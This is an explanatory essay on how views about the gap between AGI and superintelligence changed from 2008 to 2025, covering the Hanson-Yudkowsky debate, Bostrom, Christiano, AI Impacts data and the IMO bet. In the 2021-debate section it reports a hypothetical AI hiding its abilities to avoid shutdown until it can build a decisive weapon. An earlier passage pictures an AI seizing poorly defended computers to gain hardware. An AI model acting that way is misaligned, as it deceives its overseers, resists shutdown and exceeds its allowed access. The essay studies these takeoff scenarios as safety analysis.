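# How views on the gap between AGI and superintelligence changed, 2008 to 2025

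## What is the gap, and why did many expect it to be very short in 2008?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a capable human can. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. The gap is the time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, and most writers call the transition between them a takeoff. Some use the word more broadly. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses it for AI's rise from small to overwhelming influence in the world.

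A short gap would leave people little time to notice trouble and respond, and would make it easier for whichever project reached AGI first to pull far ahead of the others. The usual labels (fast or hard, slow or soft) don't specify the gap's length, because their meaning has changed. In 2008 a fast takeoff meant weeks or hours, but by 2025 it often meant about a year.

The idea that the gap might be short goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In a passage from a 1965 paper, reprinted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design a better machine. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", but gave no timescale in the passage. The process he described is now called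 recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses that term even for cases where humans still do almost all the work, but in 2008 it had the narrower meaning of an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with.

One could believe in accelerating progress and still expect a gap much longer than weeks. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dated human-level machines to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, sixteen years later. Kurzweil's singularity is not quite the first superintelligence, however, since he pictured the machine intelligence created in that year as a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

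### Yudkowsky's case

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether the gap would be very short. Their dozens of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared, were the fullest public discussion of the argument for a very short gap. The posts were later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence.

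Yudkowsky expected AI to undergo, at some point, a fast and local increase in capability, meaning one that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and happened inside a single project. Afterward, the AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology. It might start on nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory with a 72-hour turnaround.

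The reasoning starts from a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after t years is y = m·t, a straight line. If the owner reinvests it in more bonds, each year's gain depends on the amount already accumulated. The equation is then dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate, and its solution is the compound-interest curve y = e^(m·t).

Yudkowsky thought that human history had lacked the second kind of loop at the level that matters most, the design of the brain. Natural selection built the human brain, which then stayed much the same while people used it to accumulate science and tools. Progress was already roughly exponential because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. An AI that could redesign its own cognitive algorithms would add another loop, because each gain would make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky used the bond comparison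 to explain why the future might not continue past trends, and did not think anyone could solve such equations to describe a real AI.

Yudkowsky therefore argued that a process that feeds on itself should either fizzle or explode. There were familiar examples of fizzling. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can optimize its own code, but it gains perhaps 50% in speed once and then nothing more. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering rules of thumb, improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) illustrated the explosive case with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At k = 0.9994 the reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the number of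 neutrons doubled every two minutes. A self-improving AI would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength to improve at a pace that humans would find comfortable, and Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely to hit so narrow a "soft-takeoff keyhole".

Fermi's pile did pass through such a keyhole. Its reaction doubled every two minutes rather than every tenth of a second because a small share of the neutrons come out late, and because Fermi understood this and pulled the control rod out by inches. Yudkowsky's lesson was that nobody understands the space of possible minds nearly as well as Fermi understood the pile.

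One reader of the posts objected that m can take any value, so there is no keyhole. The objection is correct about the printed equation, dy/dt = m·y, in which the doubling time is 0.69 divided by m. If m is 0.35 a year, y doubles every two years. If m is 253 a year, y doubles every day, and values of m in between give every speed in between.

The keyhole argument can be defended by writing growth as dy/dt = m·y^a, but it then concerns only the shape of the curve, not its speed. If a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is above 1, each takes less time than the last, and y reaches infinity on a definite date. Steady doubling requires a to equal exactly 1, which is a narrow target. But growth can accelerate and still take decades to explode. If a is 1.1 and the first doubling takes about two years, y reaches infinity after 29 years. So even if the keyhole argument is sound,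 it needs other premises to support "weeks or hours".

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a short gap was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and share most of their architecture, yet only humans build civilizations. The later steps of human evolution also did not take vastly longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky inferred that natural selection, though it searches blindly, had not met diminishing returns in improving brains at any point up to the human level, and that an AI able to search with insight should find improvements even more easily.

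Another reason to expect a short gap was unused hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might then take over badly defended computers across the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would also run on the additional hardware. An AI that succeeded might spread to five thousand times the hardware in five minutes, whereas evolution took about five million years to enlarge the hominid brain fivefold.

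The last premise was that time should be measured in computing steps. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky counted the serial operations of a 2 GHz processor, which performs about 10^15 in a week and 10^19 in a century. The range between those figures is narrow on a logarithmic scale, so a process with no reason to run at human speed would probably take less than a week or more than a century. This argument holds only if the process is limited by computing speed rather than by experiments, factories or deliveries.

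In the same post, Yudkowsky conceded that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible one year into a two-year takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson expected scanned and emulated human brains to arrive before hand-written AI, and had predicted that the world economy would then double somewhere between once a month and once a year. But he doubted that one machine could bring about such rapid change alone. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and judged that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson objected to the change being "local", whereas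 most critics objected to it being "fast".

In *What Core Argument?* (2008), Hanson guessed that an unimportant AI's capability would have to grow by over 20 orders of magnitude, "or 60 doublings", for it to become strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky's scenario allowed roughly a week for this, or one doubling every 2.8 hours. (Twenty orders of magnitude is actually about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.) At the rates Hanson forecast for economic output, 60 doublings would take between five and sixty years, at least 260 times as long as in Yudkowsky's scenario. The comparison is rough because economic output and AI capability are different quantities.

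Hanson's first reason for doubting a gap of 2.8 hours was that growth rarely depends on one loop. Dozens of factors develop together, many speeding up others, but "usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can pick two quantities that increase each other, leave out everything that slows them down, and derive infinite growth. A real foom would need a loop far stronger than all the effects that slow it.

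The second reason was precedent. Hanson counted three times in the last few million years when growth rates rose suddenly and stayed up: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He thought the gains had spread more equally each time. AI Impacts later searched estimates of gross world product for abrupt accelerations, meaning that output doubled in some period without ever having doubled before in even four times that period. It found two, both before 3000 BC, and the faster doubling took a thousand years.

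Hanson also cited a small team that had tried something like recursive improvement. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

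Yudkowsky thought the right comparisons were instead the origin of life and the origin of human minds, since only those had changed what was doing the optimizing. Engelbart's team had used better tools, but with the same human brains. Yudkowsky also argued that economic models fitted to a world of fixed human brains could not predict what happens once the researchers speed up too. He asked whether advances in computing would really have come on the same dates if the chip designers themselves had been running on the latest chips for fifty years. Hanson pointed to his own growth model, which included computer-based workers, but Yudkowsky replied that it left out minds faster than human ones.

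Hanson later called his precedents a "useful, if weak" guide. They are quite strong evidence against a gap of a week, but much weaker evidence against a gap of five years, which his own forecast allowed.

### The sequels of 2011 and 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. The audience favored Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson again granted that growth could be very quick worldwide, and asked how local it would be.

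By then they had found the crux, or something close to it: how much of intelligence comes from a few powerful architectural insights? Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function. Hanson compared it to whatever makes New York a better city, which is spread over thousands of little things. If Yudkowsky was right, one team could find the missing piece and leave everyone behind. If Hanson was right, advantages would be small and would leak. Hanson now had a fuller answer about chimpanzees as well. Humans pulled ahead by accumulating culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it and a great deal afterwards, so their dominance is no evidence of a better brain design. (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another answer in 2018.)

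Yudkowsky's 2013 report tried to turn the disagreement into a research problem. Its central quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by putting a given amount of thought into improving itself. Yudkowsky sorted the possible returns by a metaphorical k.

- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that cognitive work w returns only log(w). Reinvesting then gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from w = 1,000, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915 again, so the process stalls almost at once.
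- With k slightly above 1 there is "intelligence combustion". AI takes over more and more of the economy's thinking, growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With k far above 1 there is an intelligence explosion on the 2008 pattern.

The report argues for the third, but calls for formal models that historical evidence could refute. Yudkowsky's outline of it on the forum LessWrong, *New report* (2013), lists the minimal conditions for starting a foom as a "great open uncertainty", a more guarded position than "weeks or hours". Hanson's view had not changed that year. He argued that history had seen dozens of growth factors come and go but only three great accelerations, so one more factor, even the ability of AIs to redesign their own minds, seemed unlikely to produce a fourth on its own.

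### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, set out the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Bostrom's model is a single line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how these two terms change. If the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, this gives Yudkowsky's dy/dt = m·y, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance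 falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise twice. Investors and researchers would pile in as AI neared human level. Then would come what he called the crossover, the point at which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might well be low, since an AI could buy more hardware or read what humans had already written. His three classes of takeoff became standard:

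| Class | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days |
| Moderate | Months to years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries |

He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. A fast or moderate takeoff could take anywhere from minutes to years, a broader range than his reputation for predicting an overnight explosion suggests. Yudkowsky's fallback figure of two years falls well within the moderate class.

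Grace rewrote the chapter as a ten-step argument and did not think it succeeded. Much of her doubt concerned the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times faster than the last. This feedback matters much only when a project supplies nearly all of its own inputs, and most projects buy nearly everything from the rest of the world. The discussion below the post also raised a problem with the spare resources. An AI that can read at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, as the language models of the following decade did.

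### How widely did people hold the fast view?

People who were there remember a very short gap as the normal expectation among rationalists, the community that grew up around *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong. One later participant on LessWrong complained that newcomers "miss how fast people were actually talking about". The blogger Scott Alexander, explaining Bostrom's worry to general readers, described a hard takeoff as an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and had begun building a ring around the sun by February 1. The community's summary of Yudkowsky's argument, quoted in a LessWrong rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the likelihood of progress on a human scale "unbelievably low".

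This evidence does not show how many people in the community held the fast view. The closest thing to a count is the Jane Street vote, but it is a poor substitute because the audience was at a trading firm, the question was about control rather than pace, and the room split almost evenly. The record does indicate that the community's most prominent writers on the subject held the fast view and that others treated it as the position to argue with. Outside the community, it was a minority opinion. Hanson said in 2008 that the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would not estimate anything like it, and later surveys of AI researchers supported his claim about them.

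Many insiders also disagreed. Several commenters in 2008 pointed out that compilers and programming tools had been helping to improve software for decades, and expected programming to go on being automated piece by piece. *The Curve of Capability*, a post on LessWrong, argued that each doubling of resources yields roughly the same gain. It gave the example of two memory upgrades that had felt much the same to its author: half a megabyte added to an Amiga and, some twenty years later, 2,048 megabytes added to a Dell. In chess, similarly, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. Yudkowsky had already accepted this for brute-force search, but denied that it held for minds that understand the structure of a problem. Phil Goetz, a frequent critic in the comments, complained that when he said outcomes other than foom were possible, Yudkowsky kept replying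 that foom was possible.

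## Why did many researchers turn to a gradual takeoff from 2018?

On February 24, 2018, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace each published a list of the arguments for a sudden takeoff, and neither found any of them compelling. They had each thought of making such a list independently. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that the debate had changed hardly anyone's mind.

Researchers then began to change their minds. Christiano wrote in 2018 that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. A few years later Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who disagreed with Christiano, thought that lots of people, possibly most, held views similar to Christiano's. Both men were giving their impressions rather than citing a count.

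### A worse version usually comes first

Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" starts from the common observation that a poor version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. If an AI slightly worse than AGI would affect the world nearly as much as AGI, the world should already look very different by the time AGI arrives. Likewise, before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and researchers will use that one to work faster.

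Christiano also argued from investors' incentives. If a company could raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. The world could reach AGI without first being transformed only if investors overlooked this opportunity.

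The case for a gradual takeoff is compatible with AI improving AI until growth runs away. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in an online conversation, in which Christiano expected that when AI matched human output, its usefulness would take about a year to double, rather than weeks. The doublings might then take 12 months, six months, three months and so on, adding up to no more than 24 months however many there were. Growth would be as explosive as in Yudkowsky's picture, but people would get a couple of years' notice. Christiano thought a one-day explosion would never happen, because a system that could explode in a month would have existed years earlier and exploded first.

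Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. World output now grows at just under 3% a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%).

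So a "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. Christiano guessed that it would take years, rather than months or decades, to get from AI that could produce 50% annual growth to AI that could produce 100%. In Bostrom's 2014 classification, a takeoff of a few years is moderate.

Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means larger and earlier effects from AI, because weaker systems transform the world before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later, counting from today. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence. If two people agree on that date, the one who expects a slow takeoff must expect more upheaval before it, but people who disagree about takeoff speed rarely agree on the date.

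Although Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### How often does technology jump?

Christiano's argument depends on the historical claim that technologies rarely arrive without a predecessor that is nearly as good, which Grace and colleagues set out to check. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and gives its size in years of progress at the old rate. For example, a measure might have stood at 600 units five years ago and been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, it has made 100 years' progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity.

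By 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance brought more than ten years' worth of progress, so it judged the base rate of such jumps to be very low. It then considered reasons why AGI might be an exception, three of which go back to the 2008 debate.

- **Human evolution.** Humans are far more successful than other apes after a short stretch of evolution, so AI might jump at the same point. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, such as science. Engineers who did aim at those things could probably build something humanlike but somewhat worse first. It is also unclear how much of human success comes from better individual brains, as opposed to language and other ways of thinking in groups.
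- **The intelligence explosion.** AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop. AI Impacts replied that such loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It wanted a specific reason to think this one exceptional, or a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth.
- **One simple algorithm.** If intelligence depends on a single idea, whoever finds it might leap ahead. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare.

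The reply about the intelligence explosion is the weakest of these. As AI Impacts noted, an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the last. The rarity of discontinuities is therefore poor evidence against a smooth takeoff that lasts a year. Alexander later illustrated this with Everest in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. Every spot on the mountain's face is only slightly higher than the spot a millimeter away, but the face is still too steep to ski down safely.

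Smooth progress can also feel abrupt to the people living through it. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of growth is the same.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), to which AI Impacts kept adding cases until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

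| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and a clear break with the trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 clear breaks of a century or more, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. At least one such break occurred in 32% of the trends, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so the figure is roughly an upper bound for technology in general. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

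Grace moved slightly away from the gradual view after finding, in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), that large discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". On average, they accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. There were sharp, lasting changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

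The details partly support both sides. Features such as a ship's size jumped more often than overall performance did, which fits Christiano's view that progress is smoothest where people are trying hardest. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper. The Atlantic flight, however, is the kind of case Yudkowsky had in mind. Airplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times faster than the best liners. AI could similarly improve for years while lacking one ability it needs to have a large effect.

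### The argument of 2021

Yudkowsky read "Takeoff speeds" in September 2021 and answered it passage by passage before Christiano joined in. He granted that precursors nearly always exist, but denied that 95% of the technology gives you even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of Fermi's team, who had an almost critical pile an hour before they had a critical one, and it was useless as a power source. The Wright brothers had no earlier prototypes that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

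Christiano's side cited the agricultural and industrial revolutions, world output, chess programs, computers and ships as its own examples. Ships are an awkward choice because the *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and is one of AI Impacts' ten events. Alexander called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Either side can find a comparison that supports its conclusion. Christiano had already conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule, but they do not show whether AI is also an exception.

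Christiano argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI companies do want usefulness, he argued, so they will adopt such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales shoot up overnight, but only because its managers had missed something obvious.

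Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for does not matter here. He argued that a fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape brain into one that can design nuclear plants, so there must be designs in which a small change brings a huge gain in generality, and AI researchers might come across one. On this argument, the human case shows that such a step is possible, and Christiano's answer bears only on whether researchers would take it early, while their systems are still weak. This division seems right, and it makes the chimpanzee comparison rather weak evidence for either view.

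Alexander also worked out the timescale the comparison would imply if taken literally. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, and animals have been evolving for some 500 million years. The same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. He called the comparison very forced, but even this favorite analogy for a sudden takeoff implies a year rather than a week.

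Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvement may well come before great self-improvement, but pointed out that Christiano's slogan doesn't specify the gap, which could be five years or five days. He repeated his 2008 reactor comparison, in which a tiny change separates fizzling from runaway growth. For AI, he suggested a gap of a month, or possibly an hour. This is a good objection to the slogan, but Christiano based his estimate of a year on the speed at which AI was already improving. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure that speed in a meaningful way.

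Yudkowsky also thought there would be no warning in economic statistics because regulation would limit AI's effect on growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, since approval takes up most of the time. An AI that could drive a car would still need governments to allow it on the road. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world ended. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block factories, robots, solar panels and chips.

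The other reason was that an AI has a motive to hide its abilities if it expects people to shut it down when they discover them. In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, and its IQ doubles every six months, so its best plan is to do nothing remarkable for a year. Both points are compatible with perfectly smooth progress in AI, so they count more against Christiano's test than against his view of how the technology will develop.

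Christiano mainly objected that Yudkowsky took credit for surprises such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, without having predicted anything specific. He thought AlphaGo was a surprise because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the records, and that this would not happen in an industry spending trillions. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Yudkowsky answered that inventors often succeed outside the areas where most of the money is going. The two looked for bets that would be settled before the end of the world and found very few.

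### The Olympiad bet

The bet they did find concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six hard problems for high-school students. They staked credibility, not money, on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which they later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem.

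Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano accepted the result, according to a later comment on his post. Both models failed on the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving.

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky two to one. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have gained much less, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. But two to one is a small shift, and both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

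Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. A Google system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Christiano had foreseen that an AI with four attempts would have a fair chance of getting an easy year.

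The bet is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano noted in advance that theorem proving had attracted little money and had no clear trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would not test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields. But he also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that bursts of engineering effort matter more than steady scaling. Two-to-one evidence for a hard takeoff would justify a slightly smaller increase, from 30% to 46%.

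In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed a bet on economic growth, which would have been more relevant to the takeoff debate. The bet was on whether automation would cause growth to exceed 10% in four consecutive years before 2045, and he put the chance at about 25%. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

### What has happened to world output?

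As of late 2026, world output is still growing by only a few percent a year and has not doubled in four years, or in eight. This neither refutes nor supports Christiano, because his test concerns which of two events happens first, and neither has happened. The steady improvement of AI models, which people sometimes cite as a slow takeoff in progress, doesn't settle the question either, because his definition is based on world output.

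Kokotajlo thought it was a mistake to define takeoff speed by economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Economic growth and the point of no return both follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. Companies might take years to adopt a new system, while a hostile AI would only need to neutralize its opponents to bring about the point of no return.

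Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear whose empires would shape the world. But world output was still roughly following its ancient trend, and its growth sped up sharply only around 1850. Kokotajlo cautioned against relying too heavily on the analogy, and his argument shows only that growth might lag behind power. Christiano was unpersuaded. He expected AI to shorten product development so much that companies could deploy each system widely before a much better one replaced it.

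By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A powerful AI that appears in a little-changed economy therefore produces a fast takeoff, however gradually the AI improved, if output goes from 3% annual growth to doubling within a year. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* estimates roughly how quickly AI output must grow for a takeoff to be fast, assuming that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as humans do. Total output has about doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI has added only an eighth to human output, and the takeoff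 is fast.

Whether a takeoff counts as slow also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose someone expects superintelligence at the end of 2028, with output doubling within a year soon afterward. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028. If it grew about 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow about 37% in each of the other two. People who expect superintelligence that soon therefore more or less have to expect a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if they agree with him that each AI system will be only a little better than the last.

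## How did scaling and language models change opinion?

In 2018 the case for a gradual takeoff was based mainly on the history of other technologies. Over the next five years, evidence came from AI itself, as companies trained larger and larger language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text.

### What scaling showed

Scaling means training much the same kind of model with more computing power and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as computing power rises. Before paying to train its next model, a company could therefore estimate how well that model would predict text. Particular skills, such as arithmetic, could be predicted less reliably from the curve, but successive models improved at most things.

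This kind of progress is expensive. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In 2008, Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that started on a thousand processors. At two billion operations a second each, a thousand processors would need over 300,000 years to train GPT-4. Only a few rich companies could pay for such projects, and they were selling the results long before anyone had an AI that could do all of a person's intellectual work.

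All this fitted Christiano's picture much better than the idea of a small team making a sudden breakthrough. Christiano has since said that one reason he doubts Yudkowsky's judgment is that Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still expects something like the old scenario, guesses that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance now see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks most of them rate the old scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". These are his impressions, but as an informal check he opened a forum for alignment research at random, and scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that did not take language models for granted.

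Yudkowsky instead concluded that reality could be more extreme than the part of his argument he was sure of. In September 2021 he told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He had been sure only that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the ablest mathematicians of the twentieth century, could improve itself into a strong superintelligence. The two agreed on names for the stages. AI might first go down a "slide", gaining ability as people scaled up its training. At some point it would reach an "edge" and then "fall", improving out of control. Yudkowsky could not tell from his theory how fast the slide would be.

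On this reading, the smooth curves describe the gradual progress that comes first and cannot rule out a sudden jump later. That is consistent, but it gives up much of the 2008 picture, in which an AI became capable mostly by rewriting itself. If money and data can produce most of that capability, people get years of useful but imperfect systems before any jump. The evidence for Hanson's side of the old argument is mixed too. A single training method works for law, poetry and computer code, which looks like the powerful general design that Yudkowsky expected. But it works by absorbing a vast stock of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's thousands of little things.

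Language models also made it harder to say when the gap begins. By early 2023 they could write coherent, well-spelled essays, which many people cannot, but could do hardly any jobs from start to finish. In 2025 Byrnes still denied that they were AGI, because none could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If AI passes people in one ability after another over many years, it will already be far ahead in most of them when it catches up in the last. The gap could then be very short even though progress was gradual.

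### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2015, Scott Alexander imagined a hard takeoff in which an AI only as smart as a cow on January 1 proves the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of the month.

AI did help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but on a very different schedule. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs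 had accepted the proof.

Claude reached the claimed proof gradually. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Over the years before that, successive models had each become somewhat better at mathematics. The final stage was quick, however, with the proof coming only 16 months after the first gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. Between the two, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

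So Alexander's estimate of a month was wrong for AI's progress from below the level of human mathematicians to above it. This is weaker evidence about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because an AI can surpass people at proving theorems before it can do all their other work.

### Davidson's model

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Takeoff speeds report*. Its model tracks the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by each task's share of people's earnings in 2020, rather than a single AGI moment. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace all the people doing those tasks. Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time it takes for that percentage to rise from 20% to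 100%.

The model ranks AIs by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The largest AIs of the time had used about 10^24 operations in training. The model's median requirement for AGI was 10^35, give or take about ten orders of magnitude.

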